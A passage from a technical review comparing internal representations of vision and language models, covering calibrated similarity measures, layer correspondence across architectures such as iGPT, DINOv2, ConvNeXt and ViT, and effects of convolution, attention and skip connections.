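Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. All the model pairs remained more similar than chance. However, the tendency for more capable language models to be more similar to vision models largely disappeared for measures that depend on all pairs of images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already removes the bias from comparing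 each image with itself, it fell from 0.65 to about zero. For neighbour overlap, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The models agreed on which images were close neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

They did not repeat the comparison of 78 vision models, but width cannot explain its trend because the comparison used neighbour overlap with a fixed number of images. The correction matters more for studies that compare vision models by CKA, especially if the models differ in width.

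### How fine the agreement is

Even shared neighbours can mean little if the set of images is small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the vision model DINOv2 with a language model. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 in a set of 1,024 images and captions, but 0.008 in a set of 15 million. In a small set, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there are few other cars. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make. When the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the set, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the images within a category differently.

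Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overlap falls at least partly because comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions as the set grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are less than the closest millionth. The fall therefore does not show that the models have stopped agreeing about coarser distinctions.

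Their measurements also include pairs of vision models. They increased the set from 256 to 16,384 images, always with k = 10, and fitted the overlap as a power of the number of images. The median exponent was −0.57 for pairs of a vision model and a language model, −0.21 for ten pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for four pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. At these rates, a set 64 times as large leaves about 42% of the original overlap between two vision models and about 9% between a vision model and a language model. Vision models agree with each other on finer distinctions than they do with language models, but their agreement still weakens as the distinctions become finer. Koepke and colleagues, by contrast, report that agreement between models of the same modality remains stable in larger sets. The difference may come from the choice of models, so a new pair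 of vision models should be tested with sets of several sizes.

### Which images are close, and how close they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which images are related, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences with a measure that covers the whole set of images but ignores the exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the images with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share.

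Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two models placed the images at different distances. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell to about 6%. The increase with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter measure must lower them.

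Shi and colleagues question how much global structure the tree captures. A minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no established trend with model size.

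They also question whether calibration has ruled out global convergence. When the score is the best of many layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance score tends to set the chance threshold, even if a different pair has the highest real score. In one family of language models, this changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes, so neither figure establishes a trend. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend between CKA and model size in any of the four families they tested.

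How researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as which score they choose. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activations before comparing models. Without this step, the trends with model size in the middle layers of one language-model family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

One possible reason for agreement on order but not on distance is that training objectives scale distances differently. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model with two contrastive objectives. If one learner ends with a squared distance D between two images, the other ends with

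2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant of the model. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The second distance remains larger, so both learners have the same neighbours, but the ratio between the distances shrinks.

Trained networks did not follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the same two objectives on 500,000 small images. By a standard fixed in advance, the networks in all 64 pairs differed even in which images they placed close together. Rescaling distances in this way also explained almost none of the differences between the pretrained vision and language models. Models therefore differ in more than their scale of distances, and similar objectives do not guarantee similar final representations.

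### What vision models share in the penultimate layer

Most of this dispute concerns pairs of vision and language models. Mahner and colleagues compared only vision models, and always used the penultimate layer, so their results bear directly on shared endpoints. Of their 162 models, 99 were CNNs and 51 were transformers. Each model processed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers computed a matrix S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it as

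S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for a certain texture. Photographs are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions.

This gave 8,100 dimensions. For every pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and measured each match by the squared cosine between the two columns. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A score of 1 would mean that the dimension recurs exactly in every model. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and the median for the full set of models was 0.22. Independent runs for the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, which is a practical ceiling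 for these scores, and the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of it.

When people looked at the photographs with the highest values on a widely shared dimension, they could usually say what the photographs had in common. For 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, it was an object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Only 4% of these dimensions showed no clear pattern, compared with 78% of the least shared. Values on the most widely shared dimensions also varied mainly between kinds of object, while values on the least shared varied mainly among photographs of the same kind. This fits the finding that models' representations agree more on coarse distinctions than on fine ones.

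Removing a dimension that models did not share reduced the accuracy of the approximation of S about as much, on average, as removing a widely shared one. Two models can therefore agree on many object categories and still differ in much of what determines each model's similarities.

Mahner and colleagues then looked for properties of models that predict higher universality. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classification task, architecture had no statistically significant effect, although the confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.29 for the share of variance explained) does not rule out a moderate one. Averaging over all other models could also hide separate groups, because if CNNs agreed mainly with CNNs and ViTs with ViTs, universality would partly reflect how many models of each kind were in the set. Universality also did not correlate with the number of parameters (0.08) or with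 ImageNet accuracy (−0.04).

Mahner and colleagues' result for accuracy seems to conflict with that of Huh and colleagues, possibly because the two studies measured agreement differently. Huh and colleagues measured agreement among models of similar competence, and their set included many weak models trained on unusual images. Mahner and colleagues measured each model's agreement with their whole set and related it to accuracy on a single task. Competence might separate poor representations from good ones without making the best classifiers any more alike.

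The training task had a clear effect in one controlled comparison. The Taskonomy models are ResNets with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different visual task. Models that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. The type of task explained about 60% of the variance in universality, but all the groups had low averages, from 0.05 to 0.12. Training on a narrow task can therefore give a model rather different final representations from another with the same architecture and data.

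Mahner and colleagues also repeated their content analysis at three earlier depths. At each depth, people found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret, and the proportion of dimensions that showed objects or concepts increased towards the final layers. Models therefore share interpretable properties well before the final representation, in an order consistent with a progression from appearance to objects. These results describe what the layers represent but don't show how the models compute it.

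### What counts as a shared endpoint

Two vision models have shared endpoints if their final layers, chosen in advance, agree clearly more than they would if the images were shuffled, and nearly as much as retrained copies of each model agree with each other. This agreement is specific to a set of images and a level of detail. For trained vision models in general, the evidence best supports agreement about broad object categories and which images are close together, but not about exact distances or all the differences between images of the same object.

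How closely the final representations agree affects what a comparison of earlier layers can show. Suppose a CNN and a ViT have a similarity score of 0.5 in both their middle and final layers, while retrained copies of each model score 0.9 at both points. The difference in the middle layers is then no evidence that the models reach similar final representations by different steps, because their final representations differ just as much. If the final score were 0.85, the same middle score would suggest that the models represent the images differently in the middle layers and more similarly by the end.

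## Which layers correspond across models

Mahaut and Baroni compared the layers of four large vision models to test whether the models pass through similar intermediate representations. Layers at similar relative depth usually matched best, but iGPT did not follow this pattern, and DINOv2 and ConvNeXt each differed from the rest in other ways.

### Four models and 10,000 images

The models cover two kinds of architecture and three training objectives:

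| Model | Parameters (millions) | Architecture | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 1,362 | Transformer | Next-pixel prediction |
| DINOv2 | 1,136 | Transformer | Self-distillation |
| ConvNeXt | 350 | CNN | Classification |
| ViT | 304 | Transformer | Classification |

Each model processed the same 10,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Mahaut and Baroni chose an early, a middle and a late layer in each model. They then computed the information imbalance between these layers and every layer of all four models, in both directions. A low score from layer A to layer B means A predicts which images are neighbours in B. A separate map of all pairs of layers showed the same pattern as the chosen layers.

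### Layers at similar depth match best

Within a single model, the arrangement of the images generally changes gradually. In DINOv2, the imbalance with the early or the late layer grows in proportion to the number of layers in between. ViT also changes gradually, but its middle layers already resemble its late ones, which suggests that most of the change happens in the first half.

Layers in different models also usually match best when they are at similar relative depths, early with early, middle with middle, and late with late. Mahaut and Baroni call this the distance rule. The colour-first and shape-first models from the earlier example would break it, because the middle layer of each resembles the other's final layer (CKA 0.71) more than the other's middle layer (CKA 0). If large models often differed in this way, the rule would not hold.

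Even the best-matching layers can match poorly. Between the late layers of different models, the imbalance is often 0.4 to 0.6. With 10,000 images, an imbalance of 0.4 means that an image's nearest neighbour in one model has an average rank of 2,000 in the other. A minority of images with very distant neighbours can raise this average, so the rank for a typical image may be below 2,000. But the imbalance is still far higher than one would expect if the models arranged the images in the same way.

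### Where the four models differ

All of iGPT's layers resemble each other, with an imbalance of at most 0.15 between any two. A layer of another model therefore predicts all of them about equally well, so relative depth does not determine which iGPT layer it matches. In ViT and DINOv2, the early layers predict iGPT best, while in ConvNeXt the early and middle layers do so about equally well. iGPT's middle layers are especially close to the first five layers of ViT. By this measure, most of iGPT corresponds to the early layers of the other models.

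Some of this difference may arise before the first layer. iGPT reads a reduced version of the image row by row, as Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) point out in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. Its input therefore lacks details that the other models receive.

DINOv2's last layers, from about layer 34 onwards, are the hardest to predict. All imbalance scores from other models to these layers are above 0.4, and the score from iGPT's early layer to layer 35 reaches 0.92, which is close to no relation. In the other direction, DINOv2's late layer predicts iGPT's layers with an imbalance of 0.6 or lower. It predicts ViT's layers at 0.4 or lower, compared with about 0.6 from ViT to DINOv2. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2's late layers hold more information than those of the other models. The scores between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt fit this conclusion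 less well, because they are about 0.5 in both directions, which suggests that each model has information the other lacks.

ConvNeXt changes irregularly from one layer to the next. The imbalance measured against its own middle layer is about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of such changes between adjacent layers is at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other models. The same jumps appear when another model predicts ConvNeXt's layers, but the curve is smooth when a single ConvNeXt layer predicts another model, because only the other model's layers vary. The irregularity persisted when Mahaut and Baroni used 100,000 images, so a shortage of images does not explain it. Relative depth is therefore only a rough guide to which ConvNeXt layer corresponds to a layer in another model, because the layer next to a good match may be a much worse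 one.

### What neighbouring images have in common

Information imbalance can show that two layers group images differently, but not which properties they group them by. Mahaut and Baroni therefore searched 100,000 images for the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a sporting dog. In the early layers of all four models, the neighbours had green, natural backgrounds. In the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often dogs, and often in the same position as the original dog. In the late layers of DINOv2, ConvNeXt and ViT, they were dogs, frequently of the same breed, and these models shared several neighbours. iGPT's late neighbours had no clear connection in meaning, and one particular dog appeared among its neighbours at all three depths.

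To test this on more images, they measured three low-level properties in 2,000 photographs: the density of edges, the warmth of the colours (red compared with blue) and the roughness of the texture. For each property, they selected the 100 images with the highest values, the 100 with the lowest and 100 from the middle, which gave nine groups. They then counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. In a random arrangement, 15.2% of neighbours would do so.

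In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of neighbours shared a group. This share fell considerably towards the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but remained high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it rose to 51% in the middle layer before declining slightly. Colour mattered more for iGPT than for the other models. When only edges and texture were considered, iGPT's early layers grouped images much less than the other models' early layers did, and its later layers grouped them only slightly more than those of ViT and ConvNeXt.

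They used ManyNames, a collection of photographs that several people had labelled, to test whether images with similar representations also had similar meanings. The score is the number of labels two images share divided by the number of different labels they have in total. If people called one image "dog" and "puppy" and the other "dog" and "animal", the score is one third. For 50 randomly chosen images and their ten nearest neighbours, the score increased with depth in DINOv2, ConvNeXt and ViT. In iGPT it was low throughout and highest in the middle layers.

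Three of the four models therefore arrange images by appearance first and by meaning later. DINOv2's late layers still group images by both appearance and meaning, while the classifiers' late layers rely much less on low-level properties. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this difference could account for at least part of what the other models cannot predict in DINOv2. The two findings are consistent, but they do not show how much of the unpredicted part comes from colour, edges and texture.

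A separate experiment supports the result for iGPT. Acevedo and colleagues, who include Mahaut and Baroni, took 1,000 pairs of photographs, each showing two different objects of the same class, and split the pairs into two sets. At each layer, they used a measure called information imbalance to check whether photographs that were neighbours in the first set had partners that were neighbours in the second. The imbalance should be low in a layer that represents mainly the class, and it would be 1 if the pairs were unrelated. In DINOv2 it fell steadily to about 0.35 near the last layer. In iGPT it was lowest, at about 0.65, 42% of the way through the model, and then rose to about 0.85 at the end. This suggests that iGPT gains some information about classes, which then has less influence on how later layers arrange the images.

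Mahaut and Baroni found the same decline when they trained linear classifiers on each layer for three other sets of images: small photographs of objects, pictures of food, and a benchmark of everyday objects and animals. Accuracy increased with depth in DINOv2, ConvNeXt and ViT, but in iGPT it began to fall about halfway through the network.

### Why ConvNeXt changes irregularly

To test whether ConvNeXt's jumps affected what can be decoded from its layers, the researchers trained a separate probe for each ImageNet class at every layer to decide whether an image belonged to that class. They defined the roughness of a class's accuracy curve as the standard deviation of the changes in accuracy from one layer to the next. Roughness was 0.080 for "bloodhound" in iGPT, a smooth case, and 0.395 for "pizza" in ConvNeXt. Accuracy for pizza reached 100% in an early layer, dropped to 50% for several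 layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. More classes had rough curves in ConvNeXt than in the other models, and different classes reached their highest accuracy at different layers.

Mahaut and Baroni take this as a sign that individual ConvNeXt layers specialise in different subjects. But the test is noisy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and they held out a tenth of the images for testing, so each probe's score depends on about five images of its class. Noise alone would not explain why ConvNeXt's curves were rougher than the other models' under the same test, but it could exaggerate the jumps for single classes. When one probe covered all the classes of a dataset, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose much more smoothly, so the network as a whole may gain information about classes steadily even if the curves for individual classes are irregular.

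Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the locality of convolutions may explain why the supervised ConvNeXts change less smoothly from layer to layer than the transformers. Their comparison of other ConvNeXts suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. One has the ConvNeXt architecture but was trained with the self-supervised objective of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Another, ConvNeXt V2, was trained to reconstruct masked images and also has an additional normalisation step. Both changed more smoothly than the supervised ConvNeXts, though less smoothly than the transformers. Since the first model has the same architecture as the supervised ConvNeXts, its training must account for some of the difference. Mahaut and Baroni leave open whether the cause is the larger amount of data or the additional terms in the training objective.

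### Models of different sizes

The same appendix compares models of the same family at different sizes. Four DINOv3 transformers, with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all follow the distance rule, and size makes little difference. The rule also broadly holds among three ViT classifiers with 6, 87 and 304 million parameters, although the smallest and largest predict the middle and late layers of the medium-sized one less well.

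Size matters much more in the supervised ConvNeXts. In the three smaller ones, with 29 to 198 million parameters, information imbalance jumps by as much as 0.9 between layers. An early or late layer resembles only the layer next to it. The middle layer resembles a wider range of layers but is very different from the first ten and the last ten. A result for one large ConvNeXt may therefore not apply to the smaller versions, even though they have the same kind of architecture and objective.

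### What the four-model comparison leaves open

The models in the main comparison differ in architecture, objective, size and training data all at once. DINOv2 and iGPT, which keep low-level information until the end, are the two models trained without labels, but they are also more than three times as large as the two classifiers. Mahaut and Baroni attribute the difference mainly to the objectives, but they note that DINOv2's wide layers can also hold more information. Comparing ViT with ConvNeXt is the fairest test of architecture in the set, because both are supervised classifiers of similar size. Both lose low-level grouping with depth, but only ConvNeXt changes irregularly. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using convolution rather than attention, because the two architectures differ in many other ways.

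The study also lacks reference values for judging how good a match is. It includes no retrained copies or untrained networks, and it uses shuffled images only for the chance level in the test of low-level properties. Without the score for two retrained copies of ViT, for example, readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.4 between ViT and another model is a close match or a poor one. The study also does not count how often a layer's best match lies at the same relative depth, as Kornblith and colleagues did for copies of one network. Its distance rule instead describes the general shape of the curves.

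Even a good match between layers would not show that the models carry out the same operations. If two models had exactly equivalent representations before and after a step, the step would have the same overall effect on those images in both, even if the models computed it differently. But with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, quite different steps could connect the layers. Mahaut and Baroni also compared accumulated representations rather than the residual update each layer adds, so two layers can match because of what earlier layers computed. Their results support similar representations at similar depth and, in three models, the same order from appearance to meaning.

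### Retrained copies and untrained networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) provide the missing reference values for other models in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. For each of four CNN architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19), they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also compared every layer of each architecture with every layer of the others.

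Instead of comparing neighbours, they fitted a map from one layer's activations to the other's and measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the real ones on images they had held out. They used three kinds of map:

- a linear map, which may rotate, stretch and mix the units in any way. A high score means that each layer's activations are linearly predictable from the other's.
- a rotation or reflection, which keeps all distances between images. A high score means that both layers arrange the images in a similar shape.
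- a pairing of units, with partial matches if the layers differ in width. A high score means that individual units respond alike.

To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the activation at the centre of each feature map in convolutional layers. A random position gave the same trends.

Layers at similar depth aligned best between different CNN architectures, whether the researchers allowed rotations or only paired units. This was true for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100. The relative-depth pattern therefore does not depend on information imbalance or on the four models in Mahaut and Baroni's main comparison. But the study never compares a CNN with a ViT, so it cannot confirm that the pattern holds between them.

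Alignment between retrained copies of a model, which share its architecture, objective and data, was highest in the first layers and declined with depth. This was true of the supervised CNNs, two ResNet-50 copies trained by contrastive learning, and copies of a ViT classifier. The decline may partly explain why DINOv2's last layers are hard to predict, but it would not explain why those layers predict other models better than other models predict them.

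With rotations allowed, training raised the average alignment score between copies by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second. Untrained copies therefore reached about 41% of the trained score in the first half and 17% in the second. So a match between early layers is weaker evidence of similar learning than an equally good match between late layers, because more of it comes from the images and the architecture. In the earliest convolutional layers, training hardly changed the alignment and sometimes reduced it.

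Mahner and colleagues ran a similar check on penultimate layers by repeating their analysis on untrained versions of the 79 distinct architectures in their set. The untrained networks shared some dimensions with one another, but these were very different from the dimensions that trained models share. Similarity scores within a group of untrained networks can therefore match those within a group of trained networks even when the two groups represent different properties of the images.

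### How early in training the layers align

Kapoor and colleagues also measured alignment after each of the first ten passes through the training images. Most of it appeared during the first pass, well before accuracy stopped improving. To check that the copies were not simply following the same path towards a later solution, they compared each stage with a fully trained network and again found most of the alignment after one pass.

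They conclude that the networks become similar more because of the shared images, the architecture and the early course of training than because of the final solution to the task. This conflicts with one of Huh and colleagues' explanations, that networks become similar because few representations work well for demanding tasks. *Contravariance Theory* defends a version of that explanation and cites the study as evidence that layers correspond in order.

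The timing does not settle the disagreement, because one pass through ImageNet involves 1.28 million labelled photographs, and the networks have learned a good deal about the task by then. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores might miss later changes that matter for the task. But the result does show that two networks can have well-aligned layers long before they reach their best accuracy, so alignment alone is not evidence that they have reached the same final solution.

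### Whether individual units correspond

Pairing units is a stricter test than rotation and, as expected, gave lower scores, but the CNNs still scored much higher than chance. In copies of ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 depending on the layer. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one copy's activations, which mixes the units but preserves the arrangement of the images, the range fell to 0.15–0.58. The copies had therefore learned many of the same individual units, not only similar arrangements of the images.

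In copies of the ViT, the same rotation made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that activation functions may explain the contrast with CNNs. The CNNs set negative activations to zero, and a general rotation would make some activations negative again. Only reordering the units keeps every set of non-negative activations non-negative, which gives the individual units a special status. ViTs use a smoother function inside their blocks and often have none at the penultimate layer, so the representation there can be rotated freely. If this explanation is right, matching individual units between a CNN and a ViT could miss a similarity that comparing whole layers would reveal.

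### Matching all the layers at once

Researchers usually match each layer of one model separately to the most similar layer of the other. Several layers may then match the same layer, leaving others in the second model unmatched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers together. Each layer of the first model distributes the same amount of weight among the layers of the second, and each layer of the second must receive an equal share. The method finds the distribution with the smallest total mismatch. It does not require early layers to match early layers, and if the models differ in depth, it can divide one layer's weight among several.

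They applied it to DINOv2 and masked autoencoders of various sizes, which are all ViTs but have different training objectives, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs. When the method could only pair units, some matches followed the order of the layers and others were noisy. When it could also rotate the representations, early layers consistently matched early layers and late layers matched late ones. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that individual ViT units have no special status.

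Rotation also improved the scores, which are correlations between a layer's real activations and those reconstructed from the other model. For the largest DINOv2 and the smallest masked autoencoder, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.58. Finding the best partner for each layer separately, also with rotations, gave only 0.29. The joint method did better than separate matching in all ten pairs of models. It scored 0.78 to 0.85 for the four pairs with the same objective and 0.58 to 0.73 for the six pairs with different objectives. Models of different sizes aligned better with their own family than with the other, even though both families had the expected order of layers.

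Because the method must use all the layers equally, it would assign some iGPT layers to DINOv2's late layers even if every iGPT layer most resembled DINOv2's early ones. The matches can therefore show whether layers correspond in order, but the scores are needed to judge how well they correspond.

Shah and Khosla found that separate searches often failed to recover the order of the layers. One likely reason is that neighbouring layers in models with skip connections are so similar that small differences decide which one matches best. If so, relative depth would reliably indicate the general region of a match but not the exact layer. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, argue that a layer's number cannot determine which layers correspond, because networks vary in their number of layers and units, and what a layer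 represents depends on what all earlier layers have learned to compute. They trained a separate network to predict similarity scores from the architecture and the weights leading up to each layer, without running the two models on any images. Its predictions were good enough to select closely matching layers in models it had not been trained on.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that layers at corresponding depths are also the most similar in language models. The middle layers of different language models resembled each other as much as the early and late ones did, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that similarity between vision models declined with depth.

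### The match depends on the images

Most of these results come from photographs of objects, which resemble the images in the models' training data. Kapoor and colleagues also tested retrained copies on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and photographs with inverted colours. The early layers aligned about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged. They diverged most on the sets that the networks classified least accurately, and this relationship was stronger in deeper layers. Two networks may therefore share late processing steps for ordinary photographs but not for unusual images.

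de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, found a similar dependence when they compared different models. They used the CNN VGG-19 and three transformers: DINOv2, iGPT and the image network of CLIP, which learned to match images with texts. Each of their six sets had 5,640 images, ranging from random black and white pixels through three kinds of artificial texture to photographs of textures and objects. For each pair of models, they reported one minus the information imbalance for the two layers that matched best, so that a higher score means a closer match.

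VGG-19 scored about 0.75 with the transformers on photographs of objects, about 0.5 on photographs of textures, and low on artificial textures. The transformers matched each other closely on everything except random pixels. The images also affected where in VGG-19 the representations changed. On photographs of objects, its layers formed an early and a late group, but on the simplest textures the second half of the network was nearly uniform. Two models' layers could therefore match closely on one set of images and hardly at all on another.

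de Paolis and colleagues consider architecture the most likely explanation for the difference between VGG-19 and the transformers. But VGG-19 was the only CNN in the study and also the only model trained to predict class labels, so the objective could have contributed.

The close agreement between iGPT and the other transformers seems to contradict Mahaut and Baroni, who found that iGPT was the main exception. But the two studies treated the models differently. De Paolis and colleagues cut off extreme activations in the transformers, which can change which images are neighbours. They also selected the best pair of layers at any depth, so iGPT could score well if one of its layers matched an early layer of DINOv2, even if the two models had little in common at the same relative depth.

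## How convolution, attention and skip connections change the intermediate steps

Convolution, attention and skip connections each limit what a layer can do, so a CNN and a ViT trained on the same task and images can go through similar stages at different depths.

### What each component allows

With 3-by-3 filters, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, and a unit in the second depends on a 5-by-5 patch. After n such layers the patch is 2n + 1 pixels wide, so ten layers cover only 21 pixels. CNNs widen the patch faster by reducing the resolution between groups of layers, because one step on a coarser grid spans more of the image. Even so, a CNN has to process small regions before it can relate distant ones.

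In a ViT's attention step, the update to patch i is a weighted sum over all patches:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from patch j, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Each layer computes several such sums in parallel, each by a part called an attention head. A head can put nearly all its weight on adjacent patches, much like a small convolution, or spread it over the whole image. Training determines which it does, whereas the design of a CNN fixes the range of each convolution.

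Skip connections affect how much earlier content remains. If h₀ is the input to the first block and F₁, F₂ and so on are the updates, the representation after L blocks is

h_L = h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_L

Skip connections add each block's update to its input, so every later representation contains all the earlier updates unless a later one cancels them. A standard ViT keeps its vectors the same size throughout, so the updates add up from the first block to the last without being converted. A ResNet changes its resolution and number of channels between stages, so its skip connections must convert the earlier updates to the new format.

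### ResNet and ViT layers match unevenly

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made the founding comparison of the two architectures in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using two ResNets and four ViTs. For most of the analysis, all six had learned to classify JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, so the training data and objective were the same. They computed CKA between all pairs of layers, counting intermediate results inside the blocks as layers.

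Early and late layers were much more alike in the ViTs than in the ResNets, whose layers formed distinct stages. Layers in the two architectures matched in order, but at different relative depths. In one pair, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT had no good match in the ResNet. Other pairs also differed in this way. For example, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 were most similar to the lowest 30 of the largest ViT.

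The ViT therefore needs fewer layers than the ResNet to reach similar representations. The ViT's last third, which has no match in the ResNet, is harder to interpret. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly change the class token. A ResNet has no class token because it averages its final maps over all positions. When they trained a ViT that averaged its patches instead, its late patch vectors were less closely tied to their positions in the image, as in a ResNet. Some of the difference in the late layers may therefore come from how the models form the final representation, not from attention.

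Attention may not be essential to the rest of the pattern either. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches but combines them with small fully connected networks instead of attention. In a preliminary comparison, its layers behaved more like a ViT's than a ResNet's. Having access to the whole image in every block, or keeping the representation the same size, may matter more than attention.

### Local and global attention heads

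Raghu and colleagues measured how far each attention head in their ViTs reaches. They averaged the distance in pixels between a patch and every other patch, weighted by the attention between them, over 5,000 images. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a patch 16 pixels away and 10% on one 160 pixels away has an average distance of about 30 pixels. In the two lowest layers, some heads were local and others spanned much of the image. Early convolutional layers have no equivalent of these wide-reaching heads. In the two highest layers of the ViTs, all heads were global.

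Attending over longer distances doesn't necessarily produce different features, so the researchers also grouped the first block's attention heads from most local to most global and compared each group's output with early ResNet layers. CKA fell steadily as the average distance grew. The local heads therefore produce representations similar to those of early convolutions, while the global heads produce different ones. This is weaker evidence that distance causes the difference than training models with only local or only global heads would be, because the heads all come from trained models and may differ in more than distance.

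Raghu and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly each input pixel affects the centre of a layer's output. In the ResNet, the area of influence grew gradually with depth. In the ViT, the area became much more global about halfway through the network, although the centre patch still had a strong influence. The centre patch had much less influence on the output of the attention step alone, before the skip connection added back the step's input.

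### What skip connections carry

For each block, the researchers divided the size of the carried content by the size of the update:

‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

The content carried by skip connections was much larger relative to what each layer adds in a ViT than in ResNet-50. The balance also varied within the ViT: the class token changed little in the first half of the network, while the patches received large updates, and the reverse was true in the second half. Comparing networks by their class tokens could therefore match different layers than comparing them by their patches.

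In the most direct test of cause, ViTs were trained without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, so the similarity between early and late layers in ordinary ViTs depends on skip connections. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

Removing all the skip connections has a larger effect. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) compares the effective rank of small ViTs with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. In nine-block models without skip connections, it fell from about 39.7 after the first block to 11.3 at its lowest point. It stayed much higher in the models with skip connections. In two of the eight nine-block runs without skip connections, the activations collapsed to about one direction and the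 models classified images no better than chance.

This collapse is avoidable. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers without skip connections train effectively with suitable starting weights, optimisation and scaling of attention. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) proposes weakening skip connections by multiplying the carried content by a factor between 0 and 1 in each block, to encourage more abstract features in deep layers. With a factor of 0.9, content from ten blocks earlier would shrink to about 35% of its original size. Skip connections therefore influence which intermediate steps a model learns, but do not restrict it to one sequence.

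### How training-set size changes early attention

A ViT has to learn to attend locally, and some ViTs need a lot of data to do so. When Raghu and colleagues trained their two largest kinds of ViT only on ImageNet, the lowest layers did not learn local attention and the models performed much worse. A smaller ViT, ViT-B/32, learned it from ImageNet alone and performed about as well as it did with JFT-300M. The researchers conclude that using local information early is important for good performance, although their evidence is a correlation across a few models.

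Early layers needed less data than late ones. ViTs trained on only 3% of JFT-300M had early layers very similar to those of ViTs trained on all of it, but their late layers differed more. That 3% is still about nine million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet, so this result does not conflict with the finding that large ViTs trained on ImageNet lack local attention.

Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, repeated the comparison with much smaller models and datasets. They trained a six-layer ViT and a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy was:

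| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.4% | 54.3% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 70.7% | 95.8% |

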